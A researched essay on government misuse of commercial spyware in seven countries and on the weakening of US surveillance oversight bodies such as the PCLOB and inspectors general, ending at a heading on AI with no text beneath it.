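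Proving who ordered an infection is harder than proving that it happened, and many official denials rely on this gap. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, says it sells only to governments but does not usually name them. Investigators have to infer the customer from the choice of targets, leaked invoices and occasional official admissions. An operator that attacks dozens of Catalan politicians is more likely to be working for Spain than for Indonesia, but that inference would not be enough for a conviction.

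### Poland

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus in 2017, with much of the money coming from a justice ministry fund for victims of crime. The national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) was then in power, and V-Dem classed Poland as an electoral democracy.

The first public proof came in December 2021, when Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phones of a lawyer, a prosecutor and Krzysztof Brejza, who had run the main opposition party's campaign in Poland's 2019 election. Someone had hacked Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, mostly in the months before the vote. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages during the campaign, and a court later ordered it to apologise. Politicians from the ruling party, PiS, at first dismissed the reports, but in January 2022 the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, admitted that Poland had Pegasus.

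PiS lost power in 2023. In April 2024, the new prosecutor general told parliament that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. PiS says it needed Pegasus to fight crime and used it only with court approval, against people it had good reason to suspect (Notes from Poland, *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware*, 2026). This is probably true of many of the 578. But court approval is a weak defence in the political cases. Judges rarely refused surveillance requests, and the requests did not mention that the agency would use Pegasus, so a judge who thought she was approving a phone tap could have been giving the agency years of someone's stored messages.

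A Polish parliamentary committee investigated for more than two years. In a 700-page report drawing on 77 witnesses, it concluded that both the purchase of Pegasus and its use against the government's opponents were illegal (naTemat, *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?*). In a separate investigation, prosecutors have questioned 236 witnesses, given 44 people the legal status of victims and named nine suspects (Monroy, 2026, *Pegasus scandal in Poland*). In late November they charged a former national police chief. Haberler's *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (2026) reported that they were also expected to charge Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister, and Bogdan Święczkowski, the suspended president of the Constitutional Tribunal.

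Ziobro may never stand trial. He fled to Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government gave him political asylum, and moved to the United States after Orbán lost power. Poland has asked Washington to extradite him.

PiS calls all this revenge. That suspicion is understandable, because the acting prosecutor general is also the justice minister in the government of Donald Tusk, who says the previous government used Pegasus to monitor him, his family and his lawyer. No criminal court has yet tested the main accusations. The evidence of infections doesn't depend on Tusk's word, though, because foreign researchers found several while PiS was still in office.

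During the investigation, Poland's domestic intelligence agency also examined the system and found that the anti-corruption bureau had not fully controlled it, a problem that nobody in Poland seems to have considered when buying the software. Smalley (2026), in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*, reports that the server that infected phones stayed under NSO's exclusive control and that the bureau lacked passwords for many administrator accounts. NSO could technically reach the data that the bureau collected, but prosecutors have not said whether it did. A judge or inspector would therefore have had trouble checking how the bureau used Pegasus, because the bureau itself could not fully verify what the system was doing.

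Poland's surveillance law has changed less than its government. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland's rules on secret surveillance violated the right to privacy. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish privacy group, told naTemat that the committee's report should lead to legal change and not end the discussion. If Poland convicts a few people but keeps weak rules, a later government could do the same with newer spyware.

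### Hungary

V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, so what Orbán's government did is evidence about elected rulers but not about democracies. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected as possible targets. About 300 were Hungarian. A number's presence on the list did not prove an attack, but Amnesty's technicians found NSO's Pegasus spyware on several of the Hungarian phones, including those of two reporters at the investigative outlet Direkt36.

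That November a senior member of Orbán's party said the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, but insisted that everything had been legal. He may well have been right, because Hungary had kept the system of ministerial approval that the European Court of Human Rights faulted in 2016. The data protection authority found no violation in the cases it examined, and prosecutors closed their investigation in 2022.

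Orbán lost power in 2026. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, ordered a review of the secret services, and on December 4 he announced that it had found systematic abuse of their powers. ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026) reports that 40 cases might lead to prosecutions and that journalists, influencers and politicians may have been among those monitored. It isn't clear how many of these cases involved spyware. According to ma.hu's *Kémkedés gyanúja miatt is nyomoznak a Gundalf-ügyben*, police are also investigating an alleged secret-service operation against Magyar's party before the election for suspected espionage and unlawful surveillance.

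These are accusations by a new government against the old one, and no court has ruled on them. Hungary has also yet to decide who should approve surveillance in future. Hüttl (2026), in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik*, calls Magyar's promise of self-restraint a rare chance to debate how the law could prevent political spying. The chance may not last, because a government that has just taken over the secret services will probably have less reason to want such limits after it has used the services for a few years.

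### Greece

V-Dem classed Greece as a liberal democracy in 2021, when someone was using Predator spyware on ministers, military officers, journalists and an opposition leader. The Record cites local reports of more than 90 Greek targets in 2020 and 2021.

In 2020 Greece's intelligence service, which reports to the prime minister's office, tapped the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist. He suspected surveillance and asked the country's communications privacy authority whether his phone was being tapped. In March 2021 parliament barred the authority from telling people about national security wiretaps, so it could not tell him. A year later Citizen Lab found that his phone had also been infected with Predator spyware. Greece's highest administrative court eventually ruled the ban unconstitutional.

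The European Parliament's technicians checked members' devices on request, and in the summer of 2022 they found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, a Greek member, with Predator spyware. By then he was leading Pasok, a centre-left opposition party. Greece's intelligence service had also been wiretapping him. The head of the service lost his job, as did Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis's chief of staff, who was also Mitsotakis's nephew. Mitsotakis called the wiretap a mistake and said he had not known about it. His government has always denied buying or using Predator.

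The denial is hard to accept at face value. The privacy authority found that the intelligence service had been tapping more than two dozen of the Predator targets around the same time. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a private operator had independently chosen so many of the same people. Even so, the Supreme Court's prosecutor cleared the intelligence service and political officials in July 2024.

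An Athens court did convict the businesspeople, on February 26, 2026. They were Tal Dilian, the former Israeli intelligence officer who founded Intellexa, two of his associates and the owner of a Greek company that allegedly bought Predator. Each received 126 years and eight months. Human Rights Watch's *Greek court finds spyware executives guilty* (2026) reports that the law capped the time to serve at eight years because the offences were misdemeanours, and that the court suspended the sentences until the appeal, which was due to start in December.

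Dilian then said he would not be a scapegoat, because Intellexa sold only to governments. In July, according to Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026), he stated in a court document that he had lawfully sold Predator to the Greek authorities. As a convicted man, he has a motive to blame his customer, but he is also one of the few people who would know whether the sale took place. Two opposition parties asked prosecutors to act on his statement.

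The Supreme Court's prosecutor shelved the wider case again on November 17. Μουστάκα (2026), in *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών*, reports that a serving intelligence official had made the latest request to reopen it. Koukakis has taken his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that Greece never carried out an independent and effective investigation. Eight other targets are suing Intellexa and people linked to it for €1 million each. Their case is due to be heard in April, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). The prime minister's nephew has sued journalists who covered the affair, and a court rejected his second such lawsuit in July.

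In December 2022, Greece also passed a law that made it a crime to sell or possess spyware but let the state acquire it under rules to be set by decree. The law therefore limited private users more clearly than officials.

### Spain and Italy

Unlike the governments in the earlier cases, the Spanish and Italian governments admitted some of the surveillance and could show that someone outside the intelligence service had authorised it. V-Dem classed both countries as liberal democracies at the time.

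In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that at least 65 people connected to Catalonia's independence movement had been targeted with Pegasus or a similar product, Candiru, mostly between 2017 and 2020. They included members of the European Parliament, lawyers, activists and every Catalan president since 2010. Citizen Lab said strong circumstantial evidence pointed to the Spanish authorities, but it did not conclusively identify the operator.

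The director of Spain's intelligence service, Paz Esteban, then showed a closed parliamentary committee a Supreme Court judge's authorisations for 18 people, including Pere Aragonès, Catalonia's president. Catalan leaders had held an illegal referendum in 2017 and some later protests turned violent, so a judge could have had real grounds for some of these orders. Nobody has produced an authorisation for the other 47 people. The intelligence service may have hacked them without one, or someone else may have hacked them.

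The government dismissed Esteban that May. It also announced that an unknown attacker had used Pegasus on the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and his defence minister. Sánchez led a minority government that needed the votes of Aragonès's party, which probably explains why Esteban lost her job so quickly. Spain's courts have made much less progress. A judge investigating the attack on Sánchez had to close the case in 2023 because Israel did not answer his requests for help. He later reopened it with information from France but ran into the same problem. Israel licenses NSO's exports, so foreign courts can rarely get the company's records without Israel's help.

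Italy's affair began in January 2025, when WhatsApp warned about 90 people in some two dozen countries that someone had targeted them with Graphite, spyware made by another Israeli company, Paragon. The Italians it warned included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who run a charity that rescues migrants at sea. Fanpage had embarrassed Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni by filming extremists in her party's youth wing.

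Parliament's intelligence committee reported in June that the services had lawfully used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia in an investigation of illegal immigration. It found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato. A week later Citizen Lab confirmed an infection on the phone of a second Fanpage journalist, which made it harder to believe that the site had been hit by chance. Paragon said it had offered to help establish what happened to Cancellato and ended its Italian contracts when the government declined. Its decision cut off the tool before any Italian court had ruled on its use. The government said that accepting the offer would have exposed secret activities.

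### Mexico and India

Mexico and India had large numbers of targets and very little accountability. In 2019, one or more spyware operators used a flaw in WhatsApp to attack 1,223 people in 51 countries over about two months. A document from WhatsApp's later lawsuit against NSO lists 456 of them in Mexico and 100 in India. These figures show where the targets were, not which governments attacked them, but foreign governments are unlikely to account for totals that high.

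V-Dem classed Mexico as an electoral democracy at the time. The government bought Pegasus in 2011 to fight drug cartels. From 2017, Citizen Lab and Mexican groups found that it had been used to target journalists, lawyers for the families of murdered women, international experts investigating the disappearance of 43 students, and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. President Enrique Peña Nieto admitted that the government owned Pegasus but denied using it on critics.

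Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office as president of Mexico in December 2018 and promised to end such spying, but it continued. Researchers later found infections from 2019 onwards on the phones of journalists and human rights workers who had been examining abuses by the army, and leaked army files included a report on one of these people. One target was Alejandro Encinas, López Obrador's undersecretary for human rights. The president said he had told Encinas not to give the spying any importance. The only person prosecuted was a technician at a private company, who was accused of spying on the journalist Carmen Aristegui. In January 2024 a judge accepted that someone had used Pegasus on her but acquitted the technician for lack of proof that he had done it.

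V-Dem classed India as an electoral autocracy by 2021, when the leaked list of possible targets included Indian opposition politicians, journalists and even ministers. The government neither confirmed nor denied owning Pegasus. That October, India's Supreme Court appointed a committee of experts and wrote that national security could not give the state "a free pass". The committee found malware on 5 of the 29 phones it examined but could not say that it was Pegasus, and the chief justice said that the government had not cooperated. The report was still sealed in April 2025, when the judges said that there was nothing wrong with a country owning spyware and that the question was whom it was used against. The government had refused to tell them.

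### Why some cases had consequences

| Country | V-Dem class at the time | New governing party since? | Main consequence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Electoral democracy | Yes, 2023 | Nine suspects; former police chief charged |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | Yes, 2026 | 40 possible cases under review |
| Greece | Liberal democracy | No | Two officials out; four businesspeople convicted, pending appeal |
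| Spain | Liberal democracy | No | Intelligence chief dismissed |
| Italy | Liberal democracy | No | Paragon's contracts ended |
| Mexico | Electoral democracy | Yes, 2018 | One technician tried and acquitted |
| India | Electoral autocracy | No | Supreme Court inquiry with a sealed report |

Forensic proof from outside the state was close to essential. None of the seven governments revealed its use of spyware against critics before outsiders found it. But Mexican and Indian targets had that proof too, so it can't explain why some cases went further than others. It mostly determines which cases are known, and there may be others in countries where nobody has checked the phones.

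A change of government seems to matter most for investigating officials. While PiS was in power, Ziobro was both justice minister and prosecutor general, so any prosecutor who wanted to investigate the spyware purchase worked for the man whose ministry had helped pay for it. Theories of democratic restraint suggest that the prospect of losing office should have deterred PiS from spying on its rival's campaign chief, but it did not. When PiS lost office, its officials became exposed to investigation.

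Mexico is the important exception. López Obrador came from a different party than Peña Nieto, but he gave the army a larger role in public life, and the army was probably the Pegasus user under him. A new government has a strong reason to investigate its rivals but much less to investigate soldiers it relies on.

More independent prosecutors might reduce the need for an election. The Greek case partly supports this, because prosecutors and judges convicted well-connected businesspeople while the same party was still in power. But a different prosecutor twice decided that officials had no case to answer, and the court that convicted Dilian could not try people who had not been charged.

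Foreign pressure did more to expose abuse than to punish it. A European Parliament inquiry set up in 2022 concluded the next year that the Polish government had used Pegasus as part of a system for keeping itself in power, and that Hungary's had used it in a campaign against free media. It considered the Greek government's use of spyware more opportunistic. But the inquiry could not force governments to give evidence, and the Polish government refused to meet its delegation. Monroy reports that conservative parties got a proposed moratorium on spyware removed, and that the final text included no binding consequences for countries that misused spyware. A later EU law restricts the use of spyware against journalists, with exceptions for investigations of serious crimes.

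V-Dem's classes do not predict the outcomes well. Poland, an electoral democracy, has taken stronger action against its own officials than any of the three liberal democracies. These seven cases are well-known scandals, not a random sample, so they can't show how often each type of government abuses spyware.

The contrast with closed autocracies is sharper. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with links that would have installed Pegasus, and sent them to Citizen Lab. The police arrested him the next year and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, officially for what he had posted online. Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist, won a case against Saudi Arabia over the hacking of his phones, but he lived in London and sued in an English court, which awarded him more than £3 million in January 2026. Even in India, where the courts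 achieved little, Pegasus targets could bring a public case against the government and remain free.

### Limits on the sellers

Sellers have faced some penalties that their customers escaped. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a list of companies that cannot buy American technology without a licence, and it added Intellexa in 2023. In March 2023 President Biden ordered American agencies not to use commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights. The order does not ban other commercial spyware or tools that agencies build themselves.

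Both limits still stood at the start of 2026, but the government's attitude had softened. American investors bought control of NSO in 2025 and made David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, its chairman. The US immigration agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon that the Biden administration had paused for review. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its financial sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, including Sara Hamou, whom the Athens court convicted two months later.

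WhatsApp sued NSO over the 2019 attack and won. In May 2025 a California jury awarded it about $168 million. The judge later cut this to around $4 million but permanently barred NSO from attacking WhatsApp. The ban could hurt NSO more than the damages, because messages are much of what its customers want. NSO appealed. Apple brought a similar case in 2021 but dropped it three years later, partly because it feared the trial would expose how it detects spyware.

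Blacklisting and sanctions can damage a particular company without stopping the trade, because a government that loses one supplier can usually find another. NSO lost money and staff after the blacklisting, but Google's researchers reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still attacking phones through newly discovered flaws, more than a year after the first American sanctions on it.

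## Which kinds of oversight worked, and which weakened?

Courts and legislatures have stopped more surveillance than any other overseers, but they usually learned of it from leakers, journalists, or officials with a right to read the agencies' files. In the United States, most of those officials work in the executive branch, and President Trump began dismissing them within days of returning to office in January 2025. Judges ruled some of the dismissals unlawful, but their rulings returned no one to the job for more than a few weeks.

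### Nine kinds of oversight

An overseer who can read an agency's files can review it much more effectively than one who sees only what the agency chooses to show. Oversight also depends on whether the overseer can stop the conduct under review, whether the people being reviewed can remove the overseer, and whether the public learns the result. The answers below cover the United States, and most have exceptions.

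| Kind of oversight | Can it see the files? | Can it stop the conduct? | Can the executive remove it? | Does the public learn the result? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret court | Mostly what the agency shows it | Yes | No | Sometimes, years later | Limits on NSA phone-record searches, 2009 |
| Open courts | Only if someone can sue | Yes | No | Yes | Appeals court ruling on phone records, 2015 |
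| Legislative committees | Yes, if members insist | Yes, through laws and budgets | No | Mainly after a scandal | Church Committee, 1975–76 |
| Inspectors general | Usually | No | Yes | Usually, with cuts | Review of the FBI's searches, 2025 |
| Independent boards | Yes | No | So far, yes | Usually | Oversight board's report on phone records, 2014 |
| Sunset clauses | No | Yes, if Congress lets the power lapse | No | Yes | Section 215, 2015 |
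| Published statistics | No | No | Partly, by changing what it counts | Yes | The FBI's yearly query totals |
| Internal compliance staff | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | FBI audit office, closed in 2025 |
| Leaks and a free press | Only what the source provides | No | No, but it can prosecute sources | Yes | Snowden, 2013 |

No kind of oversight passes all four tests. Judges and members of Congress can stop an agency, and the president can't dismiss them, but they depend on other people to tell them what the agency is doing. Inspectors general, board members and compliance staff can read an agency's files, but they usually can't give orders, and the president can remove them. Official oversight worked best when someone who had read the files informed someone who could give orders. Canadian judges twice acted on watchdogs' reports, and the FBI changed its search software after Justice Department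 lawyers spent years reporting violations to the secret court.

Leaks did more than any official overseer to inform the American public, but they are an unreliable form of oversight. A leak depends on one person's willingness to risk prison, and nobody leaked the NSA's telegram programme in thirty years. A leaker also can't check a year later whether the agency has changed. Leaks can make agencies lose some legitimate intelligence, as Snowden's probably did.

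### Why legislators wait for a scandal

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways Congress can oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, members and their staff inspect a sample of the agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and complain, then steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols take time and mostly find conduct that bothers no voter, while complaints direct legislators to people who will be grateful for help. Congress may therefore still control an agency that it seldom inspects.

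This argument works well for agencies whose actions people notice. A farmer who loses a subsidy can call her senator. But someone whose emails the FBI has read usually doesn't know it, so she can't complain. Surveillance agencies therefore need patrols more than most agencies do.

Amy Zegart, a Stanford intelligence scholar, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that legislators have little to gain from overseeing intelligence agencies. Few voters choose a senator for supervising the NSA well, and few organised groups reward it with money or attention. Members must also keep much of what they achieve secret. House rules limit how long most members can sit on the intelligence committee, so many leave once they have learned the subject, and other committees control much of the agencies' money. Zegart blamed Congress for the term limits and the divided control of budgets, which members could fix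 only by giving up some of their own power.

Senator Ron Wyden has scrutinised secret surveillance for years with little obvious electoral reward, so electoral incentives don't fully determine how legislators behave. But he could not end the phone-records programme alone, or even describe it in public. Norway partly avoids the problem of weak electoral incentives by barring sitting members of parliament from its EOS Committee, so the committee's members don't need voters to notice their inspections.

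Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, described a cycle of attention in *Spy Watching* (2018) and earlier work. A scandal or an intelligence failure prompts legislators to investigate and pass reforms. They then inspect the agencies more carefully until their interest fades and another shock revives it. The American record fits this pattern well, but a shock doesn't always produce restraint. The disclosures of 1974 and 2013 led Congress to limit surveillance, whereas the September 11 attacks, which the agencies had failed to prevent, led it to expand their powers. Sunset clauses are meant to prompt a review on a fixed date, without the need for a shock, but Congress used its Section 702 deadlines to demand limits mainly when a scandal was fresh.

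### Following the rules and asking whether they are right

Compliance staff and lawyers are employed to check the agency, so they don't need elections or scandals to give them a reason to act. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, described a different weakness in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015). She argued that American intelligence oversight had come to consist mostly of legal rules, lawyers who interpret them and staff who check that analysts follow them. In her account, few people had the job of asking whether officials should do something once the lawyers had said it was allowed.

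The NSA had about 300 people working on compliance but did not appoint a civil liberties and privacy officer until 2014. In the phone-records programme, for example, staff worked hard after 2009 to keep searches within the secret court's limits, but nobody in that system was responsible for arguing that the government should not hold everyone's call records at all.

Compliance is still valuable, despite Schlanger's criticism. The FBI officials who ran COINTELPRO paid little attention to the law, and an agency that follows even mediocre rules is much safer than the FBI was then. Schlanger wanted agencies to have offices that would argue for more privacy than the law requires, but such offices are easy to weaken. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security moved to lay off nearly all the staff of her old office.

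Jack Goldsmith was more confident about modern oversight. He was one of the Justice Department lawyers who challenged President Bush's surveillance programme in 2004. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argued that the presidency after September 11 faced more scrutiny than in any earlier war. Reporters, government lawyers, inspectors general, judges and human rights groups all examined the president's actions, which Goldsmith called a "synopticon", meaning that many people watch one. He pointed to the CIA inspector general's critical review of the agency's interrogations and to Supreme Court rulings in favour of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. He also argued that these checks strengthened the presidency, because the public is more willing to trust policies that have survived them.

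Goldsmith was plainly right by comparison with the 1960s, when Hoover faced no secret court, intelligence committees or inspector general. But when Goldsmith's book appeared, a year before Snowden's leaks, judges and legislators had known about the phone-records programme for years and let it continue. Even when a president is under intense scrutiny, an entire programme can stay hidden from the public if the people who know about it accept it.

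The events of 2025 raise a harder problem, because many of the people Goldsmith relied on work for the president and can restrain him only if he thinks that ignoring or firing them would do him too much harm. Bush gave way in 2004 partly because he didn't want a wave of resignations in an election year. By 2020 Goldsmith was worried enough about presidential power to co-write *After Trump*, which proposes ways to strengthen the limits on it.

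### The oversight board loses its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest thing the United States has to an independent watchdog for counterterrorism surveillance. Unlike most compliance staff, its members can ask whether a programme is worthwhile as well as whether it is legal. Congress created the board in 2004 and placed it in the president's office. One member resigned in 2007 after White House staff heavily edited the board's first report. Congress then rebuilt it as an independent agency with five members, no more than three from one party. Members serve six-year terms, and the board needs three for a quorum.

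The rebuilt board had no members for its first four years and again lacked a quorum for much of 2017 and 2018. Presidents and senators of both parties had shown that they could disable it by leaving its seats empty.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reports that on January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed board members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. The White House also demanded that the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, resign. None of them had been accused of misconduct, and Trump had nominated LeBlanc and Felten in 2018. The three removals left Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in Trump's first Justice Department, as the only member.

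LeBlanc and Felten sued, but Franklin did not. They alleged that the dismissals were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone-record searches in 2009 while serving on the secret court, ruled for them. Although the law does not say that the president needs a reason to remove a member, Walton thought Congress could not have meant to let a president fire at will the members of a board it had designed to be expert and nonpartisan, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explains.

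About six weeks later, on July 1, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They held that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove an official, and that it had not done so for this board. Courts have occasionally inferred such a limit for bodies that decide cases as a court does. On the judges' reasoning, this board's members were easier to fire because it has no such power and only analyses what the executive does and gives advice.

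The two sides read the 2007 law in opposite ways. LeBlanc and Felten argued that Congress insulated the board from presidential control by setting fixed terms and deleting a line that said members served at the president's "pleasure" (MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025)). The Justice Department replied that Congress rewrote much of the statute and was unlikely to have created a limit on removal without stating it (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). Both readings are reasonable. The deletion is good evidence of what Congress wanted, but Congress has written explicit limits for many other agencies and did not do so in this law.

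The appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar dispute. It still had not decided the case by November 13, 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged it to side with the members. By then, even a complete victory could not restore the three-member quorum. Felten's term had ended, and Walton's order would have let him stay only until January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc could serve until January 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short. The board therefore can't regain a quorum unless the president nominates someone and the Senate confirms them.

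### A watchdog with one member

The board's staff can still issue reports without a quorum, under a policy the board adopted in October 2024, when it had one. On April 2, 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the staff concluded that the power was valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that the FBI could miss threats if it searched for Americans too seldom.

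The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) praised the report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) as comprehensive and as a strong case for renewing Section 702. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", after the board's only member.

The staff's conclusions may be correct. The staff can read classified files that their critics can't, and FBI officials had raised the same worry about missed threats with the Justice Department's inspector general. But the full board was useful partly because readers could compare the arguments of people who had all seen the secret evidence, and in 2026 the board had no second member who could object. The journalist Eric Tucker reported that in 2023 the board's three Democrats recommended court approval before agencies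 read Americans' messages, even though officials in a Democratic administration opposed the idea. The board's two Republicans disagreed with the recommendation.

Wyden said the new report also left out a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy, which the board had discussed in a classified annex to its 2023 report. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposed renewing the law without reforms, points out that Wyden was right when he gave a similar warning about the Patriot Act in 2011. His record is a good reason to take the new warning seriously, though nobody without access to the classified material can judge how important the interpretation is.

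The board also matters to the European Union, which partly relies on American safeguards when it lets companies send Europeans' data to the United States. PCLOB's *Events and Press* records that the board discussed its part in that arrangement with the EU's justice commissioner. This gives the administration a commercial reason to keep a board, but not necessarily one that will criticise it.

### Seventeen inspectors general

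Congress began placing inspectors general in most large departments in 1978. The inspectors can demand a department's records and report what they find to its head and Congress, but they can't order changes. The heads of some departments, including Defense and Justice, can block an inquiry on security grounds if they tell Congress.

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that the dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet departments with inspectors general. The law lets a president remove an inspector general but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed reason for each removal. Congress had strengthened the requirement to give reasons in 2022, after Trump removed several inspectors general in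 his first term. In 2025 he gave neither the notice nor the detailed reasons. The White House called the officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025).

Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could send Congress the proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. She postponed deciding on back pay and other remedies until after the Supreme Court's ruling (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*).

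The notice rule can protect an inspector general only if Congress uses the 30 days to object. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to Trump after the dismissals asking for the missing reasons. But by June a Senate committee had advanced the nomination of Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, to replace Larry Turner as the Labor Department's inspector general. Turner, one of the eight plaintiffs, was still suing to get his job back.

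Most of the 17 dismissed inspectors general audited things like farm programmes and veterans' hospitals, so the effect on surveillance was smaller than one might expect from their number. One exception was the Defense Department's inspector general, whose department includes the NSA. Trump did not dismiss the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office published its review of the FBI's searches later that year. The dismissals also had a precedent, since Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, then rehired some. But any inspector general who now investigates something the president cares about knows that a court probably won't reinstate them if they are dismissed.

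### The president's power to remove officials

The government's constitutional argument starts from Article II, which gives "the executive power" to a president. The government argues that voters can hold the president responsible for what the executive does only if the president controls the people who do it, and that an official the president can't remove isn't accountable to anyone the voters chose. Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, made this case against the dismissed inspectors general, although he had been an inspector general himself.

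The FBI's history gives some support to the argument for presidential control. Presidents could legally fire Hoover, but he stayed for decades, partly because they feared the political consequences, and an unelected official decided which citizens to harass. However, several presidents enjoyed the political information he sent them, so presidential control is a poor safeguard against abuse that benefits the president.

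The Supreme Court accepted the government's argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. By six votes to three, it struck down a law that let the president remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and it overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the wording of Article II and on debates in the first Congress in 1789. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the constitution does not mention removal and that early opinion was more divided than the majority admitted. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a ruling the same day, should be the exception.

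The decision does not settle the oversight board's case. The justices said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing rules or suing them. Under the constitution, it is now hard to protect the members of an agency with real executive power from removal. The oversight board only reads files and writes reports, so Congress might still be able to protect its members, but the appeals judges found that they have no protection unless Congress spells it out. The court also overruled the best precedent for protecting expert boards with little executive power.

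Some limits on removing officials have survived. In November 2026, *Abramowitz v. Lake* upheld a law that requires a separate board's approval to remove the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster (Pillard 2026). Congress might protect lower-ranking watchdogs the same way, but this is less likely to work for inspectors general whom the president appoints directly. The Supreme Court has not yet decided how far the president's removal power extends below the heads of agencies.

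The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could restrain agencies by requiring a quorum before they act. This makes sense for an agency that could misuse its power, but not for a watchdog, because a president can stop it from acting by leaving seats empty. Congress could instead put a surveillance auditor in its own branch, where the president could not fire anyone, but the auditor would have difficulty getting access to records. Congress's existing auditors could not see the full files when they examined the FBI's monitoring of political activity in the 1980s.

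### What still functions in late 2026

The secret court still reviews surveillance, and in March it objected to some of the agencies' tools. Ordinary courts still hear challenges, and the intelligence agencies still publish yearly statistics, including figures that embarrass them. Wyden said that the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which concern subjects such as journalists and political or religious groups, more than tripled in 2025 and that the FBI refused to explain why. Published figures can reveal such an increase, but finding the reason requires access to the files.

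Fewer people now audit the FBI. According to the Cato Institute, FBI director Kash Patel closed the bureau's audit office in May 2025 and gave its work to a division that mainly investigates misconduct and shootings by agents. The Justice Department's reviewers remain, but they work for the attorney general.

Congress has kept all its formal powers, but its leaders can still weaken a committee from within. In January 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson replaced Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee. Turner said Johnson had cited concerns from Trump's circle, which Johnson denied. The new Democratic majority will have more reason to investigate a Republican president, as theories of party competition predict.

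Reporters also continue to reveal secret rulings, but their sources face greater risks. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a rule that had kept prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in most leak investigations.

Nobody outside the government can yet tell how much abuse, if any, these changes have allowed. The FBI's improper searches for protesters and political donors took place in 2020 and 2021, and the public learned about most of them in 2023, when the audit office was working and the oversight board had all its members. Any similar searches in 2026 could take longer to become public.

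## What does AI change about the limits that held in the past?

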